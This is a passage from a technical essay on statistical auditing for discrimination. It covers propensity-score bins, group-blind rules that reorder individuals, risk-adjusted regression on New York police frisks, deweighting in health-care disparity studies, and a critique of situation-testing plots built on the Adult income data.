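The zero-gap result holds for decisions because X determines them, but it need not hold for what happens to people afterwards. Two borrowers with identical files may differ in whether their families can help them through a bad month, and if such help is less common in the protected group, repayment rates will differ at the same propensity score. The recorded outcome can also be biased, for instance if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour.

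Equal decisions combined with unequal outcomes make errors unavoidable. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of protected people and others with a given score who would repay, and let q be the share the lender approves, which is the same in both groups. A group's error rate, counting both bad loans and refused good borrowers, is at least the distance between q and its repayment rate. The two distances add up to at least |π₁ − π₀|, and therefore

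error rate of the protected group + error rate of the others ≥ |π₁ − π₀|.

Parikh and colleagues apply this bound to whole populations in which a model's decision rates are equal. It also applies to people who share a propensity score, because a group-blind rule gives the two groups the same decision rate at that score. If 60 percent of protected applicants and 80 percent of the others would repay, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 20 percentage points. Approving 70 percent of each group could split this minimum evenly, while approving 80 percent could put all of it on the protected group.

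Their experiments show how large the effect can be when a model has to produce equal decision rates across a whole population. In a test on Dutch census data, removing almost all information about group membership from a model's internal representation reduced the difference in decision rates between groups from 0.30 to 0.01. But the difference in error rates between groups, among people with the same true outcome, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the model became much less accurate.

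The case that Pfohl and colleagues consider, in which outcomes depend on X in the same way in both groups, is an exception. In that case, the groups have the same mix of characteristics and outcomes at each propensity score, so a group-blind algorithm has equal error rates for both. A persistent difference in errors within narrow bins thus points to a difference in outcomes that X doesn't capture, or to bias in the recorded outcomes, and the auditor should check for both before blaming the decision rule.

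### Models trained to remove the disparity

Some developers use group membership during training to reduce the disparity, but don't give it to the finished model. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) examined how such models affect individuals.

The first example from Lipton and colleagues is an invented set of 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary model trained on these data was 96 percent accurate, but hired women at 26 percent of the rate for men. Lipton and colleagues then applied an existing method for reducing disparities. The new model hired women at 105 percent of the rate for men by favoring long hair, and its accuracy fell to 74 percent. It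 now rejected several women with over 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired several men with too little experience because theirs was long.

The covariance formula implies that a group-blind model must bring Cov(f(X), e(X)) to zero to eliminate the disparity. Rewarding experience, which is valuable but more typical of men, pushes the covariance below zero. The model can offset this only by giving experience less weight or by rewarding something typical of women, whether or not it matters for the job.

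The second example uses about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. They also trained a model to predict gender from the applicants' other characteristics, and its predictions are in effect propensity scores. The model was weak. Given a random woman and a random man, it would rate the woman as more likely to be female 59 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Even so, the correction tended to admit borderline applicants who resembled women on paper and reject those who resembled men. Of the 43 students who lost their places, 5 were women, all with characteristics more typical of men. Five is a small number, and the bias was artificial, but the mechanism is the same as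 in the hair example.

A binned audit would miss all of this. If X includes hair length, the gaps within narrow bins are zero before and after the correction, and the total disparity is also close to zero afterwards. The auditor would have to compare how the two models rank people within the same group to notice that experienced women with short hair had fallen behind.

Lipton and colleagues favour using group membership openly, with a separate cutoff for each group. They prove that this gives the highest accuracy for any required level of parity. It also keeps people within each group in order of their predicted outcomes. On four of five public datasets, separate cutoffs brought the ratio of the groups' rates to about 100 percent at the same accuracy as the group-blind method, which reached that ratio on only one. But separate cutoffs produce within-bin gaps, so a binned audit would flag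 them and pass the group-blind method that penalises short-haired women. Separate cutoffs may also be illegal. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) note in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that American law explicitly forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

Lohaus and colleagues also tested whether group-blind training avoids using group membership. They trained neural networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with increasing pressure to equalise results between groups. In 71 of 72 combinations of attributes, more pressure tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover from the network's internal state. That alone would not prove much, given the argument by Parikh and colleagues. But Lohaus and colleagues could also closely imitate a corrected network by adding a multiple of the predicted group to an ordinary network's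 score, which is stronger evidence. When they replaced a person's predicted gender with a value typical of the other gender, up to about 30 percent of decisions changed, compared with roughly 7 percent when they retrained a network from a different random start. The effect was small where the correction had barely reduced the disparity, and they don't claim that every method behaves this way.

A later proof shows that the pattern isn't an accident of particular methods. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, extend earlier work on the most accurate group-blind rule with equal approval rates. If η(x) is the probability of a good outcome for someone with characteristics x, the rule approves that person when

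η(x) ≥ c + k · (e(x) − p),

where c is the ordinary cutoff and k is whatever number makes the approval rates equal. The rule is an ordinary cutoff that slides with the propensity score. Suppose c = 0.5, p = 0.3 and k = −0.4. A protected applicant with a propensity score of 0.1 then needs a repayment probability of at least 0.58, while one with a score of 0.6 needs only 0.38. The first could be refused at 0.55 and the second approved at 0.40. Divol and Gaucher show that such reversals within a group are generally unavoidable if overlap holds, except where the correction only adds approvals or only removes them.

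Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, found that all four methods they tested that act before or during training reordered individuals. They measured the change with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the order is unchanged and is near 0 if the old and new orders are unrelated. On American income data, one common method gave 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men, while another gave almost exactly zero in both groups.

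Goethals and colleagues also offer the best defence of reordering, which is that the original order may be wrong. If past employers undervalued mothers more than other women, a ranking of women learned from their decisions would inherit that bias, and a fair correction would have to change the ranking. They prove that reordering makes sense only when there is bias of this kind within groups, but the methods they tested don't include a check for it. In the hiring example, long-haired women had faced no more bias than short-haired women, so the order within the group needed no correction.

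## Which characteristics to include, and what a remaining gap means

An auditor can create or remove a gap by changing X, even though the decisions stay the same. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* shows why this matters. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion, and fewer Black than White employees had one. The Court ruled the requirement illegal whatever the company's motives, because a diploma had little to do with job performance.

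Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues model the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. In their model, the company promotes nobody without a diploma, and promotes employees with one more often the longer they have worked there. If half the employees are Black, 30 percent of Black employees and 70 percent of White employees have diplomas, and both groups are equally experienced, the company promotes 15 percent of Black employees and 35 percent of White employees.

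If X contains experience and diplomas, employees with a diploma have a propensity score of 0.3 and those without one have a score of 0.7. The company promotes half of the employees with a diploma in each group and nobody without one, so there is no gap in either bin. If X contains only experience, everyone has a score of 0.5, and the single bin shows a gap of 20 percentage points. Both calculations are correct. Choosing between them means deciding whether a diploma is an acceptable reason for promoting someone, and no statistical test can settle that.

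### Two opposite errors

Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor leaves a legitimate factor out of X. In the example of the lender who looked only at down payments, the auditor found gaps among applicants with equal credit scores, but these gaps disappeared once X included down payments.

Included-variable bias is the opposite error, in which the auditor adjusts for something that doesn't justify the decision or that is itself a product of discrimination. Suppose police officers record "furtive movements" for 60 percent of the Black pedestrians they stop and 30 percent of the White ones, and search exactly those people. Suppose also that people who make such movements are no more likely than others to carry a weapon. The gap in search rates is 30 percentage points if X leaves out the movements and zero if X includes them.

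The usual remedy for omitted-variable bias is to add more characteristics, but this can make included-variable bias worse. Statisticians call a regression that adjusts for everything on file a "kitchen sink" regression. If the algorithm is group-blind, adjusting for everything produces the zero gaps described earlier, whether or not the algorithm's inputs are justified.

### Comparing people at equal risk

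An earlier version of the work by Jung and colleagues, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), offers a way to avoid both errors when a decision has a clear and measurable purpose. The method, risk-adjusted regression, uses every available characteristic, but only to estimate the risk that the decision is meant to address. It then compares decisions across groups for people with the same estimated risk. A characteristic can therefore account for a gap only to the extent that it predicts risk.

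Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk, or pat down the outer clothing of, someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. They frisked 44 percent of the White people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

The researchers used frisks from 2008 and 2009 to train a model that predicted whether officers would find a weapon. They then estimated the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, including people whom officers hadn't frisked. The following table compares the results with those of simpler methods. The last column shows what each odds ratio would mean for someone whose chance of being frisked would be 44 percent if they were White.

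| Comparison | Odds of a frisk, relative to White people | Equivalent chance |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 1.7 | 57% |
| Kitchen-sink regression | about 1.2 | 49% |
| Equal risk of carrying a weapon | about 2 | 61% |

Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger because the White people officers stopped were more likely to be armed. Their average estimated risk was 2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for Black people and 1.7 percent for Hispanic people. The kitchen-sink regression made the disparity look smaller because it adjusted for factors such as furtive movements, which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly.

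A simulation by Jung and colleagues shows how the two regressions differ. In the simulated stops, the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not on race. The kitchen-sink regression, which tests for the use of race, correctly gave similar frisk rates for all groups. The risk-adjusted regression tests whether the burden on each group is justified. It showed that, at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for White people. This disparity arose because the simulated officers responded to circumstances that had little to do with weapons.

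An auditor can do a similar analysis with propensity scores by making estimated risk the only characteristic in X. If the protected group's share rises or falls steadily with risk, sorting people by propensity score is the same as sorting them by risk. Otherwise, two different levels of risk can have the same score, so it is safer to bin people directly by risk. Jung and colleagues tried this with ten bins and got similar results.

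The method depends on a good estimate of risk, which is hard to get because nobody knows whether the people officers didn't frisk were armed. Officers may also have noticed things that they didn't record. To test whether such factors could explain the disparities, the researchers assumed that an unrecorded factor could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. They chose this limit after deleting 20 important variables from the artificial data, where they knew the true disparity, and checking that the resulting range of estimates still included the true value.

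Factors other than risk may also be legitimate considerations. For example, police might have reasons to frisk more readily in some neighbourhoods. When the researchers also adjusted for the precinct and type of location, the odds ratio for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6, while the ratio for Black people stayed at about 2. Jung and colleagues later repeated the analysis in three groups of precincts, divided by the racial mix of the people stopped, and found broadly similar disparities. But in the precincts where over 97 percent of the people stopped weren't White, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in estimated risk could have reversed the result. Although that error is large relative to the average risk of 1.7 percent, the finding is less secure there than for the city as a whole.

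Even a perfect estimate of risk can't correct for people missing from the data. According to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023), frisk rates in documented stops no longer differed significantly between racial groups after a court ordered reforms. But after an adjustment for undocumented stops, officers appeared to have frisked Black people 8 to 14 percentage points more often than White people and others between 2016 and 2019.

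Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) have since applied the approach outside New York. In *Reconciling legal and empirical conceptions of disparate impact*, they used risk-adjusted disparities as one of two ways to study searches in about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Their results suggest unjustified disparities against Black and Hispanic drivers at several large agencies.

The method works less well for lending than for frisking. A lender can observe repayment only for the loans it approves, and repayment may itself reflect discrimination, for example if an employer pays members of one group less for the same work. Comparing applicants at equal risk can show that a lender treats them differently, but not whether the difference in risk between groups is fair.

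### Strong proxies and the loss of overlap

Even moderately strong proxies can leave few people to compare if X contains enough of them. If the characteristics are independent of each other within each group, Bayes' rule gives the odds of membership as a product:

e(x) / (1 − e(x)) = [p / (1 − p)] · r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ

Here rⱼ is how many times more common the person's value of characteristic j is in the protected group than among everyone else. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 70 percent of the protected group and 30 percent of the others have a certain trait. If X contains only that trait, every score is 0.7 or 0.3. With ten such independent traits, only 34 percent of people have scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and with twenty, only 11 percent do. A single very strong proxy has a similar effect. If 99 percent of the protected group and 1 percent of the others have a trait, every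 score is 0.99 or 0.01.

Overlap still holds in theory in these cases, but comparisons become very imprecise. If decisions vary equally in both groups, the variance of the gap among n people with score e is proportional to

1 / (n · e · (1 − e)).

An auditor therefore needs about 25 times as many people at a score of 0.99 as at 0.5 to measure the gap equally well.

If a proxy for group membership has no legitimate role in the decision, leaving it out of X restores overlap and avoids included-variable bias. Jung and colleagues left hair and eye colour out of even their kitchen-sink regression for this reason, and found that adding them made the bias worse. If a legitimate factor is also a strong proxy, leaving it out causes omitted-variable bias, but keeping it leaves almost nobody to compare. The auditor should then say that the data can't show how the decision-maker treats similar people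 from the two groups.

Removing a proxy from the auditor's X is different from removing it from the algorithm. In 2019 the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed protecting housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close substitutes for them. Xiang objects in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that removing such inputs does little to ensure an algorithm is unbiased, because the remaining inputs can carry the same information. The department dropped this protection from the final rule.

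### Adjusting for health but not income

Health researchers have an unusually clear standard for choosing X. In its 2003 report *Unequal Treatment*, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a disparity as a difference in the care of racial or ethnic groups that isn't due to their health, clinical needs or preferences. Under this definition, it is a disparity if Black patients receive less care because they are poorer, but not if they receive less because they are healthier. Researchers usually apply the definition by adjusting for health but not for income, education or insurance. But a lender has reason to consider income, so the same characteristic can belong in X for one decision and not for another.

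Leaving income out of X isn't enough to avoid adjusting for it, however, because income and health are related. Suppose an analyst gives more weight to White patients in poor health, so that the White group becomes as ill as the Black group. If poorer people tend to be less healthy, the weighting also makes the White group poorer, so the analyst has unintentionally adjusted for part of the income difference.

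Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, proposes a correction called deweighting, which uses two propensity scores. The full score, e(h, ses), is the probability of being Black given a patient's health h and socioeconomic status ses. The other score, e(ses), uses only socioeconomic status. The weights are

for a Black patient: e(ses) / e(h, ses)

for a White patient: (1 − e(ses)) / (1 − e(h, ses)).

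Dividing by the full score makes the groups alike in both health and socioeconomic status. Multiplying by the second score then restores the original difference in socioeconomic status. To see this for Black patients, note that the share of them with a given h and ses is P(h, ses) · e(h, ses) / p. Multiplying this by the weight gives

P(h, ses) · e(ses) / p = P(h | ses) · P(ses | A=1).

The weighted Black and White groups therefore each keep their own mix of income and education, but within each combination of income and education, their health matches that of all patients with that combination. Suppose that 20 percent of patients with a certain income and education are Black, but Black patients make up 25 percent of those who also have a particular illness. A Black patient with the illness gets a weight of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, and a White patient with it gets 0.80/0.75 = 1.07. These weights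 offset the higher rate of the illness among the Black patients.

Choi tested the method on 920 Black and 4,460 White patients in intensive care, some of whom received a right heart catheter, a tube that measures pressure in the heart. Doctors at the time believed the catheter helped patients, although the study that collected the data found that it generally did not. Doctors used it for 36.4 percent of the Black patients and 38.3 percent of the White patients. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which is a clinical reason to use a catheter. They also tended to have higher incomes, with 26 percent at $25,000 or more, compared with 12 percent of Black patients.

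The table gives the estimated difference in catheter use, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that Black patients received a catheter less often. The estimates differ by target population, the mix of characteristics over which the analyst averages the gaps.

| Method | Based on all patients | Based on Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −1.86 | −1.86 |
| Health, income and education | −0.16 | +1.51 |
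| The same, with scores fitted separately by income and education | −1.33 | +0.64 |
| Health only | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Deweighting | −2.44 | −0.35 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, and the adjusted ones have 95 percent confidence intervals between 7 and 10 points wide. The data therefore don't establish whether there was a disparity, or in which direction. The most informative comparison is between the third and fifth rows, because both use the same full scores and differ only in the deweighting step. Restoring the difference in income and education moves the estimate in both columns by about 1 point to the disadvantage of Black patients, which is about half the size of the raw disparity.

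Li and Li describe another way to restore these differences. They first weight patients by health, then rank the members of each group on an index of socioeconomic status and replace each value with the one that held the same rank before weighting. They then use a regression to predict each person's outcome from the restored values. This method relies on the regression being right, whereas deweighting relies on two sets of propensity scores. Neither method fully accounts for patients' preferences, which the definition also excludes from a disparity. Li and Li point out that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure preferences.

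### Is a remaining gap an effect of group membership?

Suppose the auditor has chosen X and a gap remains, such as the 10-point gap in the top bin of the earlier table of 2,000 loan applicants. People disagree about whether the data can support the claim that the lender approved protected applicants less often because of their group. U.S. law encourages this kind of claim since, as Xiang notes, anti-discrimination statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected characteristic.

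In the standard statistical account of causation, a drug's effect on a patient is the difference between what would happen with the drug and what would happen without it. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that this definition makes sense only for things that someone could change, at least in principle, and summed this up as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign an applicant a different race. It isn't clear what the change would involve, because an applicant of another race might have grown up in a different neighbourhood and attended different schools. On Holland's view, the auditor can report the 10-point gap but can't call it an effect of race.

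Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, reply that researchers should study how decision-makers perceive a person's race. Researchers can change that perception, for example by putting a different name on an application. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements and argue that researchers can study the causal effects of some of them, such as exposure to a racial cue. The experiment by Bowen and colleagues fits this approach because they changed the stated race in loan applications before giving them to language models.

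The auditor can also use perception to choose X. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests dating the start of the treatment to the moment the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. Anything already fixed by then can go into X, but anything that happens later may be a result of the perception. If a loan officer meets an applicant and then writes down that the applicant seemed unreliable, the applicant's race may have influenced that note, and adjusting for it could hide the effect the auditor is looking for.

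Under this reading, the auditor can say that being perceived as a member of the protected group reduced approvals by 10 points in the top bin. This claim holds only if X contains every factor that influenced the lender and differed between the groups, apart from consequences of the perception itself. The conclusion is also narrow, because the effect is zero for any group-blind algorithm, however large its disparity. In the model of Duke Power, for example, perceived race has no effect on promotion because the company considers only diplomas and experience.

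Many decisions also follow earlier ones that may have been biased and that determined who is in the data. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler and colleagues (2020) show that a researcher can still study the last decision under an assumption called subset ignorability. For prosecutors deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested, this means that among arrested people with the same X, perceived race is unrelated to how prosecutors would treat a person under either perception. Subset ignorability is weaker than sequential ignorability, a common alternative. Gaebler and colleagues argue that there is little reason to believe sequential ignorability holds in studies of discrimination. An auditor who relies on subset ignorability can draw conclusions about the prosecutors' decisions, but not about the arrests.

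Other researchers consider a hypothetical change in something other than race. In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed that a gap remaining after adjustment for socioeconomic status could represent the inequality that would remain if both groups had the same socioeconomic status. The auditor needs to know how X affects decisions, but doesn't need to define an effect of race. How X affects decisions is often easier to learn for an algorithm than for a person. An auditor who can run a group-blind algorithm can calculate exactly what it would decide if the protected group's characteristics had the same distribution as everyone else's. The disparity would then be zero. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes how some epidemiologists go further and reject the requirement that a cause be something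 people can change.

The meaning of such a gap depends on where X comes from. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* distinguishes between a person's socioeconomic position at birth, which reflects earlier history, and their position as an adult, which may partly result from how others have treated them because of their race. If the auditor adjusts for adult income, the remaining gap is at most the part of race's influence that doesn't pass through income, so a small gap doesn't show that race made little difference to the applicant's chances.

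Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, reject the attempt to separate race from everything else a decision-maker perceives, arguing that people often perceive race and other relevant features together, so that each partly determines the other. The police records contain a possible example. If an officer is more likely to interpret a quick hand movement as furtive when a Black man makes it, the auditor can't hold "furtive movements" constant while changing only race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers have to define what just treatment would be, given the social differences that make up race.

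Their objection is strongest for human judgements like this one. It is weaker for an algorithm whose inputs are numbers such as loan size, because the auditor can change one input and leave the others unchanged. Even then, the auditor has to decide whether it is fair to use those numbers. An auditor who accepts their argument can call the 10-point gap unjust only after explaining how the lender should have treated these applicants.

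Li and Li avoid the causal question by treating the gap as a description. A controlled descriptive comparison needs overlap but not the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. The auditor can therefore say that, in the top bin, the lender approved protected applicants at a rate 10 percentage points lower than others with a similar mix of the characteristics in X. That statement remains true if someone later discovers that the lender also considered payment history, though the gap may no longer be a reason to suspect the lender.

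This is the safest reading for most audits, but it makes the choice of X more important, because two auditors can describe the same lender correctly in ways that support opposite conclusions. An auditor should therefore justify including each characteristic and report how the gap changes when the disputed ones are left out. In the Duke Power model, the auditor would report a gap of 20 points among equally experienced employees and zero once diplomas are included. A court or regulator could then decide whether the diploma requirement is justified.

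## A study that plotted discrimination against propensity

Qureshi and colleagues measured discrimination for each person and then averaged the results within bins of the propensity score. In their 2016 plots, measured discrimination was lowest at scores near 0.5 and highest among people whose characteristics were most typical of the protected group. The method could produce much the same U-shape without any discrimination, so the shape does not establish that women with typically female characteristics suffer the most discrimination. A later version, *Causal inference for social discrimination reasoning* (2020), uses partly different data and new plots.

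### Fifteen neighbours

The measure comes from situation testing, a legal tool. An investigator sends two people who differ in only one trait, such as sex, to apply for the same job or loan and compares the answers they get. In 2011 Salvatore Ruggieri, a co-author of the 2016 paper, and two colleagues adapted the idea to existing records, where the analyst looks for similar people instead of sending them to apply.

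Take a woman with an unfavourable outcome. Qureshi and colleagues rescale every characteristic to run from 0 to 1, and find the 15 people in the data who are closest to her. Some are women and some are men. The risk difference is

RD = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the share of the women among these neighbours who had an unfavourable outcome, and p₂ is the same share for the men. If RD is above a threshold that the analyst chooses, the woman counts as a victim of discrimination.

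In the study's worked example, 4 of the 7 neighbouring women and 3 of the 8 neighbouring men had an unfavourable outcome. The risk difference is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196, or about 20 percentage points.

### Weighting the men by their scores

The 15 nearest people may still not be very near. If the women among them work shorter hours than the men, and shorter hours lead to lower pay, the risk difference will include the effect of hours. Qureshi and colleagues correct for this with the propensity score. They give each man the weight

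w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)),

which makes the men's mix of characteristics match the women's, because it is larger for characteristics that are more common among women. A man with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and a man with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 4.

Suppose the three men with unfavourable outcomes have scores of 0.5, and the five successful men have scores of 0.8. The men's weights then add up to 3 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 23, of which the unsuccessful men hold 3. The weighted risk difference is

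4/7 − 3/23 = 0.441.

The gap more than doubles because the men whose characteristics most resemble the women's all did well, so those characteristics can't explain why the women did badly. The correction can also lower the gap. If the five successful men had scores of 0, their weights would also be 0, and the gap would be 4/7 − 3/3 = −0.429. Scores of exactly 0 violate overlap, so this is only a limiting case.

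Qureshi and colleagues call the weighted figure the causal risk difference, but they acknowledge that the method can't handle unmeasured characteristics unless these correlate with measured ones. The figure is therefore safer to read as a description than as a causal effect.

If all 15 neighbours had the same characteristics, they would have the same score, and the weighted and unweighted figures would be equal. When their scores differ, a few people can account for most of the total weight. For example, if seven of the eight men had scores of 0.5 and the eighth had 0.95, his weight would be 19, or 73 percent of the men's total, and p₂ would depend mostly on him.

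### What the plots show

The main dataset, Adult, describes 48,842 people. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced it to a 1994 survey by the U.S. Census Bureau. Qureshi and colleagues treat women as the protected group and an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. They use logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of being female, and divide these propensity scores into ten bins of equal width.

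Their simplest plot shows the share of people with high incomes in each bin. For both sexes, high incomes become rarer as the probability of being female rises. Men have high incomes more often than women in most bins. In binned-audit terms, the disparity therefore has both a composition part and within-bin gaps that mostly favour men. The later version shows the same pattern in Census Income, a larger dataset from the same source, where the gaps between men and women are more marked.

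Qureshi and colleagues describe the people in the bottom five bins as more like men, which isn't quite right because women make up only about a third of the Adult data. By Bayes' rule, a person's characteristics are equally common among women and men at a score of about 0.33, not 0.5. A person with a score of 0.4 has characteristics that are a third more common among women than among men.

The discrimination plots show the average weighted risk difference in each bin for people with low incomes whose difference is positive. For low-earning men, Qureshi and colleagues reverse the subtraction, so a man has a positive value if low incomes are more common among his male neighbours than among his female ones. In the later version's plot for Adult, women have higher averages than men in most bins, with a few exceptions between 0.1 and 0.5. A matching pair of plots covers favouritism towards high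 earners whose own group does better among their neighbours, and shows men strongly favoured in most bins.

Weighting reduced the measured discrimination and favouritism in almost all bins, and more so in Census Income. Some of the apparent unequal treatment among neighbours was therefore due to differences in their characteristics.

### Rules for finding the worst-affected groups

Qureshi and colleagues also fitted regression trees, because a propensity score doesn't describe people in terms a reader would recognise. A regression tree repeatedly splits people by one characteristic at a time, using the splits that make the resulting groups differ most in some quantity, here the weighted risk difference. Each path through the tree is a rule that describes a group.

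For low-earning women in Census Income, the average discrimination was 17.9 percentage points. The first split, by major occupation, separated a group averaging 13.5 points from one averaging 25.8. Further splits by industry and household status isolated a group averaging 35.6 points. Among high-earning men, the most favoured group averaged −47.2 points, where a negative value means favouritism.

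These extreme figures are probably too large. The algorithm searched many possible splits for the ones that best separated high values from low, and some of the differences it found will be due to chance. Qureshi and colleagues could have checked this by computing the averages for the same groups in data they hadn't used to build the tree. The overall average of 17.9 points doesn't have this problem.

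### Income is not a decision

Whether someone in the Adult data earns more than $50,000 depends on many employers, their own choices of work and hours, and earlier events in their lives, rather than on a single decision. A gap between men and women with similar records may well reflect discrimination, but it doesn't identify anyone who discriminated. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the prediction task contrived and notes that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys.

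The $50,000 cutoff also affects the results. Ding and colleagues found that it was the 76th percentile of income overall in 1994 but the 89th among women, so few women in the data count as successful. When they varied the cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000, the size of the disparities in a model's predictions changed substantially. The bins would probably also look different if the favourable outcome were an income above the median of $26,000.

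The 2016 paper also analysed the Communities and Crime dataset, where the units are communities and the propensity score is the probability that a community is majority-Black. The outcome, violent crime, is even further from a decision. A high crime rate may be a consequence of discrimination, but no official decides what a community's rate will be. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), the dataset combines 1990 census figures with 1995 crime reports and expresses violent crime on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst has to choose a cutoff to turn this into a yes-or-no outcome, and the survey uses 0.7.

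The later version leaves out the crime data. It also leaves out a test on data the researchers had deliberately altered, so it contains no case where they knew in advance what the measure should find.

The choice of X raises a further problem. In 2016, Qureshi and colleagues removed "relationship" from the Adult characteristics because it was a proxy for sex, with values such as "husband" and "wife". But they kept marital status, which carries much of the same information because roughly nine in ten of the married people in the Adult data are men. Including it pushes married people towards the low end of the propensity scale and unmarried people towards the high end, so part of the decline in high incomes across the bins is a difference between married and unmarried people. Adjusting for marital status could also cause included-variable bias, because an employer has no good reason to pay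 married people more.

### Could chance produce the U-shape?

The discrimination plots average only positive values. Each value is a risk difference based on 15 people, so it is very imprecise. Even without discrimination, about half of the values would be positive by chance, and their average would be well above zero. That average would also vary with the propensity score, because neighbours from one group are scarce at either end of the scale.

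To see how large this effect can be, suppose everyone has a 25 percent chance of a high income, regardless of sex or any other characteristic, and all weights are equal. The true gap is then zero everywhere. The table gives the average of the positive risk differences, in percentage points, for three mixes of neighbours.

| Women among the neighbours | Men among the neighbours | Average for low-earning women | Average for low-earning men |
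|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 25 | 33 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| 13 | 2 | 33 | 25 |

The averages for women form a U, lowest near the middle and highest where men are scarce. When a woman has only two male neighbours, a single high-earning man raises the men's success rate by 50 percentage points. If neither man has a high income, the risk difference can't be positive, so she drops out of the average, leaving only women who happen to have a high-earning male neighbour.

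The effect becomes stronger if high incomes get rarer along the scale, as they do in the real data. If the chances of a high income in the three rows are 35, 25 and 10 percent, the averages for women are 32, 20 and 43 points, still without any discrimination.

The calculation also gives men a higher average than women at low scores and a lower one elsewhere. This is close to the results for Adult in the later version, where men had the higher average only at scores below 0.5. The match isn't exact, because women had the higher average in the lowest bin.

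So the selection of positive values and the scarcity of neighbours could together produce the U-shape, and the plot is not good evidence that discrimination is worst among women with high scores. There is still evidence that men and women with similar characteristics had unequal incomes. The plot of high incomes includes everyone in each bin, and men are ahead in most bins. The trees leave out people whose risk difference is exactly zero but keep negative values, which would cancel the positive ones if the differences were due to chance alone. The average of 17.9 points for women in Census Income is therefore much harder to attribute to chance than the U-shape.

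Researchers could test the U-shape by shuffling incomes at random among people with similar propensity scores and then repeating the whole analysis. Shuffling removes any link between sex and income at a given score, so if the shuffled data gave the same curve, the curve would not be evidence of discrimination. A simpler remedy is to average the risk difference over all low-earning women in a bin, including those with negative values. In the calculation above, that average is zero in every row.

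### Other versions of situation testing

Some versions of situation testing avoid the scarcity of neighbours by choosing them separately from each group. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, sort similar people into two groups by protected status, and count a person as a victim only if the two groups' outcomes differ significantly. They judge similarity only by characteristics that directly affect the decision, which they identify using a causal network, a diagram of which characteristics influence which others. An expert has to supply the network, whereas Qureshi and colleagues need only a logistic regression.

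Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, likewise draw a fixed number of people from each group and report a confidence interval for each person's result. With 15 women and 15 men, one high-earning man changes the men's rate by 7 points instead of 50. However, where men are rare, the search has to include men who are less similar to the woman in question.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also change whom the method compares. In one of their examples, a bank's algorithm rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing would look for men with similar figures. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that this ignores the influence of gender on salaries and savings, so they use a causal model to estimate what her figures would be if she were a man. The model gives a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and they compare the outcomes of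 women like her with those of men whose figures are close to these higher ones.

This version finds more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing, partly because it counts more as discrimination. The algorithm in the example is group-blind, since it uses only salary and balance, but under this comparison the bank is responsible for relying on figures that gender has already influenced. Propensity weighting instead removes differences in salary and balance before comparing the groups. The result also depends on the causal model, for which Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge there is no ground truth. They treat the model as an agreed view of the problem that experts and the people affected can dispute.

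## How binning produces false patterns

Qureshi and colleagues averaged only the positive values in each bin, which alone could have made their plot U-shaped. An audit that keeps every value avoids this problem, but its table can still show gaps that the decision-maker didn't cause, or hide real ones.

### Bins that are too wide

People in the same bin have similar but unequal scores, and protected people tend to have the higher ones. Even a group-blind rule can therefore produce a gap between groups within a bin, as in the earlier example of the lender with a cutoff at 0.5.

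The covariance formula for the disparity of a group-blind rule f also gives the size of this spurious gap. Applied to the people in bin k, of whom a share pₖ are protected, it becomes

spurious gap = Cov(f, e | bin k) / (pₖ(1 − pₖ)).

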